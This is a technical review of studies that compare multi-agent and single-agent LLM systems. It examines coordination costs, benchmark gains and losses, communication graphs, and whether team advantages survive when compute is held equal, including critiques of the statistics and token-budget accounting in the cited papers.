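Most of the scaffolds in these comparisons ran a single agent. A team of agents adds another design choice, which is who can pass information to whom. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested five arrangements:

- Single: one agent does the whole task in one loop.
- Independent: three agents work separately and never exchange messages. A final step combines their outputs.
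- Centralized: an orchestrator gives subtasks to three workers, reviews their results and writes the answer. The workers communicate only with the orchestrator.
- Decentralized: three agents debate for three rounds, each hearing from all the others, and then settle on an answer together.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also exchange some messages with each other.

### What coordination costs

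| Arrangement | Turns per task | Coordination overhead | Messages per turn | Success rate | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 7.2 | 0% | 0 | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 0 | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 0.39 | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 0.41 | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 0.24 | 45.2% | 5.1 |

A turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. If a single agent takes T₁ turns and a team takes T, the coordination overhead is

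(T − T₁) / T₁ × 100%

The hybrid team's overhead is (44.3 − 7.2)/7.2 = 515%. Despite the metric's name, the formula counts extra turns rather than messages, so the independent team has an overhead of 58% without sending any messages. Multiplying turns by messages per turn gives about 11 messages per task for each of the three teams that communicate. The hybrid team therefore uses more resources because it takes more turns, not because its agents exchange more messages.

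Kim and colleagues also report efficiency, which is the success rate divided by T/T₁. It falls from 0.466 for a single agent to 0.074 for the hybrid team. Their redundancy score, which measures how similar the agents' outputs are, ranges from 0.41 to 0.50 across the teams.

### How equal the conditions were

The first version of the study ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in all five arrangements on four benchmarks, 180 configurations in total. The benchmarks were Finance Agent (an analyst's questions about companies), BrowseComp-Plus (web research), PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) and WorkBench (office tasks), with 50 to 100 tasks each. The current version adds 80 configurations, using 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). The total is now 260 configurations on six benchmarks.

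Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same task prompts and tools. They say they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but compute was probably less equal than this suggests. A single agent could take up to 10 iterations, while the decentralized team had up to 27 (three agents, three rounds, three iterations each) and the centralized team's workers had up to 45.

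The reported token efficiency was 67.7 successes per unit of tokens for single agents and 13.6 for hybrid teams, although their success rates were almost equal. The hybrid teams must therefore have used nearly five times as many tokens by that count. Perhaps the matched budget covers only some of the tokens. Either way, the difference also suggests that part of a team's gain could come from extra work. Comparisons on a fixed thinking budget test this more directly.

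### Large gains on finance, large losses on crafting

The results differ enormously between benchmarks. This table covers the original four, with changes relative to the single agent's score:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
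| WorkBench | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.7% | Independent, −11% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.0% | Independent, −70.0% |

These are relative changes, so the 80.8% gain on Finance Agent is a rise of 28 percentage points, to 63.1%. The 70.0% loss on PlanCraft is a drop of 40 points, to 17.0%.

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the tasks divide into subtasks. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs, but each crafting step in PlanCraft changes the inventory that the next step depends on. This is plausible, but the paper's measure of task complexity doesn't capture it, since Finance Agent and PlanCraft have almost the same score (0.407 and 0.419). The measure is also partly circular, because it includes how badly teams did on each benchmark.

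The independent team's 17% on PlanCraft needs a different explanation. Its agents never communicate, so each should do about as well as a single agent with the same number of steps. The team can score far below a single agent only if each of its three agents has fewer steps or if the final step loses good answers.

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the same software and also includes an "independent" team, but this team returns the first successful attempt, or the first completed one if none succeeds, so it never discards a success. The two papers therefore use the same name for systems that could score very differently, even though the agents in both are equally isolated.

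### The ceiling at 45%

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. They report that this rule held in 94% of cases on the two added benchmarks.

If we compare each single agent's published score with that of the best of its four teams, the rule holds in 17 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception is GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where the decentralized team solved one more task than the single agent.

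But the best of four noisy scores will often beat a single score by luck, and with 20 tasks each score has a margin of error of about 20 points. If we average the four teams' scores instead, the teams did worse in all nine cases where the single agent scored 45% or more, but better in only six of the nine cases where it scored less. Chance exaggerates even this pattern, because a lucky single agent is more likely to reach 45% and make the teams look worse, while an unlucky one is more likely to fall short and make them look better.

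WorkBench, one of the original benchmarks, is also a clear exception. Single agents averaged 62.9% on it, well above the ceiling, and decentralized teams still did slightly better.

The statistical support for a 45% ceiling is weaker than the paper implies. The regression term that represents the ceiling combines the single agent's score with the number of agents, and its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks. The single agent's score alone stays significant, but the paper's first version described that score as a proxy for task difficulty. It mostly reflects that some tasks are easier for single agents and teams alike. Teams probably do help strong agents less, but 45% is at best a rough guide.

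A team can also change how models compare. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5 by 60% to 30% when each worked alone. In the four team arrangements, GPT-5 tied or led by one task. The comparison used only 20 tasks, so it suggests an interaction between model and scaffold but isn't firm evidence of one.

### What a 17-fold error amplification means

The first version of the paper defined error amplification as a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. The figure of 17.2 for independent teams can't be that ratio, because single agents failed 53.4% of the time and a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87. The success rates above give ratios of 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralized ones.

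The current version describes 17.2 and 4.4 as trace-level values, which come from analyzing the text of the runs, and defines a separate ratio for failed tasks. The trace-level values measure how errors build up during a run, not how many more tasks fail.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams had a factual error rate only 4.6% higher than single agents, while the teams that communicated had 22.7% fewer factual errors on average. A centralized team can therefore have an error amplification of 4.4 and still make fewer factual errors than a single agent.

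The more detailed error counts are easier to interpret. Single agents left out necessary context in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. Centralized teams did so in 8.3%, presumably because the orchestrator caught some omissions. Teams also add errors of their own, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. Centralized teams made such errors in 1.8% of cases and hybrid teams in 12.4%.

### Predicting the best arrangement

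Kim and colleagues fit an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and the coordination metrics. In cross-validation, which tests the equation on data not used to fit it, it explains about 37% of the variance in success rates (R² = 0.373), but they report that it correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations.

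Both can be true because picking the best arrangement requires only ranking them correctly. Suppose a single agent scores 57% and a centralized team 28%, and the equation predicts 45% and 35%. The predictions are off by 12 and 7 points, but the equation still picks the better arrangement. If the equation misjudges how difficult a benchmark is, it makes a similar error for all five arrangements, so the predicted order can still be correct.

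The 87% accuracy also comes from tests within benchmarks. The equation was fitted to other models' results on the same tasks, so its predictions for a new model could already reflect that teams do badly on PlanCraft. Random choice would be right 20% of the time, and a prediction from model ability alone was right 54% of the time. A tougher comparison would be a rule that always picks the arrangement that won most often on that benchmark.

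A test on three newer models had the opposite result, with fairly accurate predictions but wrong choices. The scores below are for BrowseComp-Plus. All three models have the same general ability score, so the predictions for them are the same.

| Arrangement | Predicted | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 52.1% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41.3% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
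| Centralized | 48.0% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralized | 49.6% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56.0% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The average error was 7.7 points, but the equation wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best in all three cases. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Still, someone choosing an arrangement for a new model is in the same position, so the 87% is not a good guide to how well the equation would work for them.

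### What changed between the versions

The revised paper makes weaker claims than the first version:

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| Cross-validated R² | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| Correct choice of arrangement | 87% | 87% |
| Effect of error amplification on tool-heavy tasks | −0.097 (p = 0.007) | +0.022 (p = 0.332) |

The first version also reported an R² of 0.89 for benchmarks left out entirely, and presented this as evidence that the equation extends to new kinds of tasks. The current version instead describes predicting success on a new benchmark as a challenge. It still reports the 87%, although both the data and the equation have changed, so the figure may be left over from the first version.

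The table of coordination metrics hasn't changed either. Its caption now refers to six benchmarks, but the single-agent success rate of 46.6% is still the average over the original four. For each arrangement, the equation uses the same value of each metric on every benchmark, so it can't account for how a team's overhead varies with the kind of task. Adding the coordination metrics raises the current R² only from 0.360 to 0.373.

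The claim that teams do badly on tool-heavy tasks is also weaker now. Each benchmark has a fixed number of tools, so the 260 configurations provide only six tool counts. The main term behind the claim is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for this (p = 0.205). The raw results don't fit the claim well either, since teams roughly broke even on WorkBench, which has 16 tools, and did worst on PlanCraft, which has four.

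### The same agents on different graphs

Kim and colleagues' arrangements differ in more than their connections, because some have an orchestrator and some allow more rounds. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) better isolates the effect of the connections. One part of its test suite, MAFBench, keeps the model and prompts fixed and varies only the communication graph. Teams of 4 to 100 agents solve coordination puzzles in which each agent can message only its direct neighbors.

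One puzzle is consensus, in which all the agents must agree on a value. They did so consistently only in the fully connected graph, where every agent is linked to every other. With 100 agents, this graph also used the fewest tokens, 2.6 million over 3 rounds. A small-world graph, which has mostly local links and a few shortcuts, used 10.7 million over 15 rounds. More links can therefore reduce token use if they let agents finish in fewer rounds.

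Agents connected in a long line need especially many rounds and tokens to reach consensus. A line of 16 agents took 31 rounds and 5.2 million tokens, about 14 times as many tokens as the small-world graph. Orogat and colleagues left out lines of 50 or more agents because they would have needed over 40 rounds.

The fully connected graph did badly on a different puzzle, in which agents have to form pairs by mutual agreement. With 50 agents, its success rate was 24%, compared with 80% for a hierarchy. But the fully connected team had three rounds to form pairs, while the hierarchy had 13. Orogat and colleagues allow 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the largest number of links separating any two agents, though smaller teams get at least eight rounds on this puzzle. The low score could come from too little time to negotiate rather than too many possible partners.

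Most configurations ran only once, and at least one result looks doubtful. A graph of 100 agents linked like neighbors on a map scored zero on the pairing puzzle, and its token count and running time are identical to those for consensus. One of the two entries may be a copying error.

The names of the graphs are also inconsistent between studies. Orogat and colleagues use the fully connected graph to represent centralized communication through a shared environment, whereas Kim and colleagues call a team decentralized when all its agents communicate with each other.

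### What passes along a connection

The format of a message can matter as much as who receives it. Orogat and colleagues had a model write a plan and then answer a question with that plan in its context. CrewAI, an agent framework, requires the plan to follow a fixed format. On 100 math problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 80% without a plan, 76% with a free-form plan and 48% with CrewAI's format. About half of the plans it wrote for CrewAI broke the format rules, so the software couldn't read them.

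Formatting errors can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4.1 never broke the formatting rules and its score still dropped from 86% to 60%. The newest models, such as Claude Opus 5, followed the format and kept almost all of their accuracy, but took much longer. Opus 5 took 9 to 15 times as long with CrewAI's plans as without a plan, depending on the benchmark.

A framework's implementation can also make a structure look slower than it is. In Concordia, a framework for social simulations, agents act through a shared environment instead of messaging each other. Concordia took a median of 30.6 seconds to answer "What is 2+2?", compared with half a second for the model alone. When Orogat and colleagues wrote a minimal program with the same structure, it also took about half a second. The delay came from how Concordia implements the environment, including extra model calls to narrate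 each action.

### When an agent may go back

A workflow's connections also determine whether it can return to an earlier step. Gharzeddine and Saab tested this by comparing their complete cyclic graphs, in which any subtask can lead to any other, with a dependency graph that lets the agent retry its current subtask or move forward, but not go back. The baseline was a plain ReAct loop, and they used GPT-4o-mini for every role.

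The table shows success rates, with the average number of tool calls on successful runs in parentheses. The task-specific graph is new for each task, while the generic graph stays the same across a whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Dependency graph | Cyclic, task-specific | Cyclic, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 33.8% (12.9) | 44.3% (34.7) | 58.2% (30.2) | 56.7% (28.7) |
| TextCraft, depth 3 | 82.5% (16.0) | 61.0% (26.3) | 50.4% (21.6) | 71.5% (22.1) |
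| Finance Agent | 12.4% (3.0) | 10.5% (3.1) | 14.3% (5.3) | 15.2% (6.0) |

The fairest test of letting an agent return to earlier steps is to compare the dependency graph with the task-specific cyclic graph, because a model plans both for each task. Allowing returns raised the score by 14 points on ALFWorld, where an agent searches a simulated house and may look in the wrong room. It lowered the score by 11 points on TextCraft, where the agent has to craft items in the right order. The TextCraft result agrees with the losses on PlanCraft, another crafting benchmark. Comparing the graphs with ReAct is less fair because ReAct also has no separate planner or router.

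The Finance Agent results are too close to rank the workflows, and they don't reproduce the large gains that Kim and colleagues found on the same benchmark. The two studies used different models and workflows, so one team's advantage on "financial reasoning" may not carry over to another.

The rules attached to the connections also matter. Both cyclic graphs allow every transition, but the generic one scored 21 points higher on TextCraft. Gharzeddine and Saab then sent the agent to a random subtask about half the time. The generic graph kept 94% of its original success rate on these tasks, compared with 34% for the task-specific graph. Gharzeddine and Saab suggest that rules written for one task are too brittle when a run goes off course.

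### The structural facts behind a team's score

Removing agents from a team can show which ones its score depends on, which a diagram of the team doesn't show. Lu and colleagues did this on PlanCraft with teams that ran on GPT-5.4. They measured how evenly the effects of removal were spread across agents, from 0 if one agent accounted for everything to 1 if all mattered equally. The value was lower for centralized and hybrid teams (about 0.6) than for the others (0.7), because removing an orchestrator can stop the whole system from working.

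When they instead gave agents a weaker model, the values for centralized and hybrid teams rose to 0.93 and 0.82. An orchestrator can therefore be essential to a team without needing the team's best model. Kim and colleagues' results for mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus also suggest this. In all three pairs of models from the same company, the centralized team scored 2 to 5 points higher when the stronger model ran the workers than when it ran the orchestrator, though these differences are small for 100 tasks.

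Lu and colleagues also asked language models to predict how a team would perform without a given agent. The predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of PlanCraft cases, so judging an agent's importance requires running the team without it.

To interpret a multi-agent score, a reader needs at least these facts:

- Who can send information to whom, and in what form. A list of connections is safer than a label such as "centralized".
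- How the team produces its final answer. A vote, a summary and a rule that returns the first success can give different scores from the same attempts.
- How many agents there are, and how many rounds and steps each one gets.
- Which model plays each role, including the orchestrator and any router.
- Whether the workflow can return to earlier steps, what triggers a return, and how often it happens in the recorded runs.

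## Single agents and teams compared at equal compute

A team of agents may score higher than one agent only because it uses more compute. To test this, researchers have to give the single agent as much compute as the team. The first such tests used agents much simpler than today's.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, compared three published coding agents with baselines that mostly just try again. (Kapoor and Stroebl later led the work on HAL.) They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, in a version that supplies example tests with every problem. The published agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, run the model's code on these tests. If it fails, they debug it, explore alternatives or have the model reflect on its mistake. The baselines are simpler:

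- Retry calls the model again, up to five times, until the code passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but makes the model's output a little more random each time.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best published agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The researchers knew of no paper that had compared its own agent with any of these baselines on HumanEval, so it was unclear whether reflection and debugging had caused the reported gains.

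Retrying works well on HumanEval because an agent can stop once its code passes the example tests. It would help less on SWE-bench, where the tests are hidden. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that reflection might be useful on harder programming tasks.

### How much of a team's gain comes from tokens

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a team in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 assigns searches to subagents running Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal research tasks, the team scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. For example, the team found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

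Anthropic thinks teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* quotes Anthropic's estimates that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team of agents about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Coleman (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, reports a later estimate of 3 to 10 times for equivalent tasks.

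The 80% is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a single agent with the same number of tokens would have matched the team. More tokens also can't always make up for a weaker model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent using multiple AI agents*, upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than giving Sonnet 3.7 twice the token budget.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a software design benchmark, the rank correlation between score and cost in dollars across 23 agents was 0.80. But better models often cost more per token, so this correlation doesn't separate the effect of using more tokens from the effect of using a better model.

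### One thinking budget, divided among agents

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this more directly by giving a single agent and several teams the same budget of thinking tokens, which include a model's intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers.

They used four models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from two datasets, FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue, and each requires combining several facts. The agents had no tools. The single agent could use its whole budget in one call, while five kinds of team divided it:

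- Sequential: a planner breaks the question into steps, a chain of workers does them in order, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- Subtask-parallel: a planner proposes independent subtasks, workers solve them in parallel, and an aggregator combines the results.
- Parallel-roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic each work on the full question, and an aggregator combines their outputs.
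- Debate: two agents answer and then critique each other, and an aggregator chooses the final answer.
- Ensemble: several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

The table shows accuracy, averaged over the eight pairs of model and dataset.

| Thinking tokens | Single | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Parallel-roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
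| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.342 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.396 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

At 100 tokens, four of the five teams beat the single agent, and debate led it by eight points. At 500 tokens and every larger budget, the single agent beat every team, but by 10,000 tokens its lead over three of them was less than one point.

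Tran and Kiela set aside the lowest budget because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. But such a small budget should hurt teams at least as much as single agents, since each agent in a team gets only part of it. A better explanation is that some of the teams used far more than 100 tokens.

### Gemini's unreliable token budget

Google's interface for Gemini lets users set a thinking budget, but Google describes the budget as a guide rather than a strict limit, with a minimum and maximum for each model. When Tran and Kiela requested 100 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the interface reported an average of 84 for the single agent and 317 for debate. A minimum that applies to every call would explain debate's higher count, because a team makes several calls. Accuracy was 0.368 for the single agent and 0.649 for debate.

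With the two open-weight models, average use never exceeded the budget. Averaging the published scores separately for the two groups gives quite different results:

| Thinking tokens | Open-weight, single | Open-weight, debate | Gemini, single | Gemini, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.263 | 0.284 | 0.318 | 0.456 |
| 500 | 0.325 | 0.287 | 0.455 | 0.474 |
| 1,000 | 0.342 | 0.291 | 0.494 | 0.484 |
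| 2,000 | 0.348 | 0.311 | 0.495 | 0.496 |
| 5,000 | 0.351 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.519 |
| 10,000 | 0.352 | 0.322 | 0.501 | 0.518 |

Most of debate's lead at 100 tokens therefore comes from Gemini. From 500 tokens up, the single agent leads debate by three to five points with the open-weight models. With Gemini, debate is usually level or slightly ahead. The case for single agents is stronger with the open-weight models, where the token limit worked.

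The token counts for Gemini are also hard to interpret. With a budget of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the interface reported 1,687 thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent, but the visible reasoning was only about 359 tokens long, nearly the same as with a budget of 1,000. The visible text may be just a summary, so it isn't clear which count is closer to the actual amount of reasoning. The sequential team also produced more visible reasoning than the single agent at the same requested budget. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the team produced about 693 tokens, compared with 390 for the single agent.

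Tran and Kiela tried to make the single agent think longer by asking it to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering. At the largest budget, the change raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on MuSiQue from 0.338 to 0.369, above the 0.354 for debate. The same prompt didn't help the open-weight models in the same way.

Even a strict token cap doesn't ensure that single agents and teams use the same number of tokens. With a cap of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Qwen3 stopped after an average of 1,462 tokens as a single agent, while debate used 4,465. The single agent was still more accurate (0.271 versus 0.244).

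### The data-processing argument

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team pass along. The argument has three steps:

1. The team produces its messages from C, so M = g(C) for some process g, which may be random. M depends on Y only through C.
2. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). I(Y; C) is the mutual information, or how much C reduces uncertainty about Y. Summarizing or rewriting C can lose information about the answer but can't add any.
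3. Suppose the best possible way to answer from M has an error rate of e. Someone who holds C could generate M with the same process g and then answer in the same way, also with an error rate of e. The lowest possible error rate from C is therefore no higher than the lowest from M.

For example, a worker might summarize ten facts and leave out the one that matters. The aggregator can't recover it, but a single agent that read all ten could have used it.

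The proof is sound, but its first step assumes that the single agent already has all the information. If a worker searches the web and finds a new document D, its message depends on both C and D, and the inequality no longer favors an agent that has only C. A single agent with the same tools could also find D, but perhaps not before its budget runs out. The documents also may not all fit in one context window. Both problems could arise in a search for hundreds of board members, the kind of task on which Anthropic's team of agents did well.

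The proof also compares the best possible uses of C and M, with no limit on computation and no account of thinking tokens. A model produces its written reasoning from the question, so by the same inequality that reasoning can't add information about the answer, yet it often makes the model more accurate. Intermediate text can make existing information easier to use, and a team's messages might do that too. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a single agent wins at an equal token budget.

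Tran and Kiela accept that real models don't use everything in their context. If a single agent overlooks the key fact 20% of the time and a team's summaries lose it only 10% of the time, the team has the advantage. To test this, they damaged Qwen3's reasoning text on MuSiQue before it answered, with a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30% of the text with random tokens, the single agent beat the sequential team 0.243 to 0.217. At 70%, the team won 0.225 to 0.200. The team also won narrowly when they masked 70% of the text, but the single agent stayed ahead when they deleted 70% of it or added up to 30 irrelevant sentences.

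The team beat the single agent only when the damage was heavy, and then by only a few points. The test also damaged the model's own reasoning, which may not have the same effect as giving it long or confusing documents.

A correct answer can appear in an agent's reasoning but not in its final answer, even when the agent has no other agents to pass messages to. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 MuSiQue questions correctly as a single agent but not as a sequential team. In 23 of these, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The same thing happened to the single agent in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

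### When many weak agents beat one strong agent

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) works out when a team should beat the best single agent with the same total budget. The theory includes three limits on teams: finite context windows, messages that lose information, and agents that make the same mistakes.

For yes-or-no questions, they measure an agent by its bias μ, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an agent that is always right. The agent's accuracy is (1 + μ)/2. A weak agent with compute x has a bias of about k·x^β, where β measures how quickly the bias grows with compute.

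The team is a tree in which groups of b agents vote and pass their majority answer up to the next level. Each level multiplies a small bias by a factor α, which falls if messages lose information or agents share errors. Every extra level brings the team closer to guessing if α is below 1, but if α is above 1, the bias of N agents grows as N^s, where s = ln α / ln b.

With a total budget B, a team can have N = B/x agents, each with compute x. Its bias is then about

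k·x^β·(B/x)^s = k·B^s·x^(β − s)

If s > β, the bias rises as x gets smaller, so it's better to have many weak agents. This inequality is Liu, Kong and Pei's condition for a team to outperform a single agent. If s < β, it's better to spend the whole budget on one agent.

Suppose agents vote in groups of three, with independent errors and no information lost in their messages. A majority vote turns a bias of μ into (3μ − μ³)/2, so α is 1.5 and s is 0.37. If one unit of compute gives an agent a bias of 0.1, or 55% accuracy, nine such agents voting in two levels reach about 61%. A single agent with all nine units would be more accurate than the team if β = 0.5, at 65%, but less accurate if β = 0.2, at 58%. If the agents voted identically half the time, s would drop to 0.20, and the team would have no advantage even at β = 0.2.

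The tree is necessary only because the context window is limited. A single aggregator that could read every agent's full message would do at least as well as the tree, by the same data-processing argument. But N messages of m tokens fit in a window of W tokens only if N·m ≤ W. In a tree, each node reads only b messages.

Liu and colleagues checked the theory only in simulations built on its assumptions, but the theory fits part of the thinking-token experiment. The single agent barely improved between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, which corresponds to a β near zero, while the ensemble rose from 0.333 to 0.420 and nearly caught up.

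### One agent that plays every role

Agents in a team often run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and tools. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) examines whether a single agent could play all the roles in turn. At each step, the software adds the next role's instructions to one long conversation and calls the model again.

The paper proves that a single agent can produce exactly the same distribution of transcripts as the team, under three conditions:

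- The same tool call always has the same effect.
- The choice of the next role depends only on the visible history and tool results.
- The model's output is deterministic, or both systems use the same random numbers.

The proof is short because, under these conditions, both systems make the same calls with the same inputs. It assumes that every agent in the team sees the shared history. If one of them starts with an empty context, such as a reviewer who shouldn't see the author's reasoning, a single agent doing the same job sees more and may behave differently.

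A single conversation can also take less compute, because each call can reuse the cached input from earlier calls. Suppose a history grows by 1,000 tokens at each of five steps. Five separate agents, one per step, that each read the history so far process 15,000 input tokens in total, while one agent processes only the 5,000 new ones. The difference is smaller if the agents' contexts have less in common, or if separate agents can share a cache too.

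The saving and the proof rely on slightly different setups. In the proof, each role's instructions replace the previous system message at the start of the prompt, which would normally make the cache unusable. The implementation puts the instructions at the end of the conversation instead, so the model's input is no longer identical to the team's, and the case for equal performance depends on the experiments.

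In those experiments, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a single agent matched teams built from the same model on benchmarks of coding, math, question answering and planning. In a pilot comparison, it also matched one automatically designed team that combined GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, a single agent can't reproduce a team whose members have truly different abilities. The researchers then built OneFlow, which searches for workflows suited to a single agent, with fewer roles and longer instructions. They report that its accuracy was similar to that of other automatic design methods and that it cost less.

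### A test with simulated customers

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested a team in customer conversations, where an agent can't plan the whole task in advance because the customer reveals information gradually. They used τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench with airline, retail and telecom tasks. In their team, only an orchestrator talks to the customer, only a database agent uses tools, and a policy advisor answers questions about the company's rules.

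The comparison set the same limit on completion tokens for the single agent and the team. Completion tokens include everything the agents write: hidden reasoning, tool inputs, messages to each other and replies to the customer. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so a limit on total tokens would mostly have penalized the team for reading the same prompts several times.

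The single agent ran first, without a limit. For each model and domain, the team's limit per conversation was four times the single agent's 75th-percentile use. This limit was generous, at five to six times the single agent's median use.

The team scored lower than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, the team scored 28 points lower on average (95% interval 12 to 44). In two of these combinations, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, where Kim and colleagues' rule predicts that a team will do better, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

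Conversations that ran out of tokens accounted for 74% of the average loss. To test whether the token limit caused this, Yang and Shi removed the limit for three combinations. On the same combinations, they also tested a stronger single agent that planned and reviewed every action, as the team did, under the team's original limit.

| Model and domain | Single agent | Team, limited | Team, unlimited | Single agent with planning and review, limited |
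|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, telecom | 32.7% | 19.3% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 44.0% | 45.3% |

With Gemini, removing the limit closed the whole gap, but the team then used 5.5 times as many completion tokens as the ordinary single agent. The stronger single agent used nearly as many tokens as the limited team and scored 24 points higher, so the extra planning alone can't explain the team's poor result. With GPT-5-nano on telecom, removing the limit made little difference. Yang and Shi didn't remove it for the strongest models, whose teams had some of the largest losses.

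The team also had a serious design flaw. Its orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the tools it told the database agent to use. As a result, the database agent followed exactly only about 25% of the orders to change data, far below the 90% minimum the researchers had set before the study. Showing the orchestrator the tool descriptions raised this to 72% in a very small trial, but the researchers didn't repeat the main experiment with this fix. The stronger single agent could see the descriptions, which may explain part of its advantage. The results are good evidence against this team, but a better-designed one might do well.

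The comparison may also depend on which model plays the simulated customer. With GPT-5-nano on airline tasks, the single agent and the team tied when GPT-5.2 played the customer, but the team won by 10 points when GPT-4.1 did. The change between the two simulators wasn't statistically significant, so it could be chance.

### What equal compute can mean

These studies all try to compare systems fairly, but they hold different things equal. Each choice leaves something out:

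| Held equal | What it ignores | What it tends to favor |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Prompts, messages and final answers | Teams that exchange a lot of text |
| Completion tokens | Everything the agents read | Teams that reread long prompts |
| All tokens | The lower price of reading and of cached text | Single agents that avoid repeated reading |
| Model calls | The length of each call | Systems that make a few long calls |
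| Dollars | Time, and future price changes | Systems that use cheap models or caching |
| Elapsed time | Work done in parallel | Teams with many parallel workers |

Matching requested budgets instead of reported token use can change the winner even within one experiment. When Tran and Kiela gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a budget of 10,000 thinking tokens on FRAMES, the ensemble scored 0.719 and the single agent 0.692. But the interface reported 4,543 thinking tokens for the ensemble and 1,210 for the single agent. At a budget of 2,000, the ensemble used 1,426 tokens, much closer to the single agent's use at the larger budget, and scored 0.558. The ensemble therefore wins by about three points when requested budgets are equal, but the single agent wins by 13 when reported use is roughly equal. Only the 13-point lead is too large to be chance.

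A limit on model calls would especially disadvantage Yang and Shi's agent team. The team needs at least two calls for any turn in which it uses a tool, one to plan and one to act, while the single agent needs only one.

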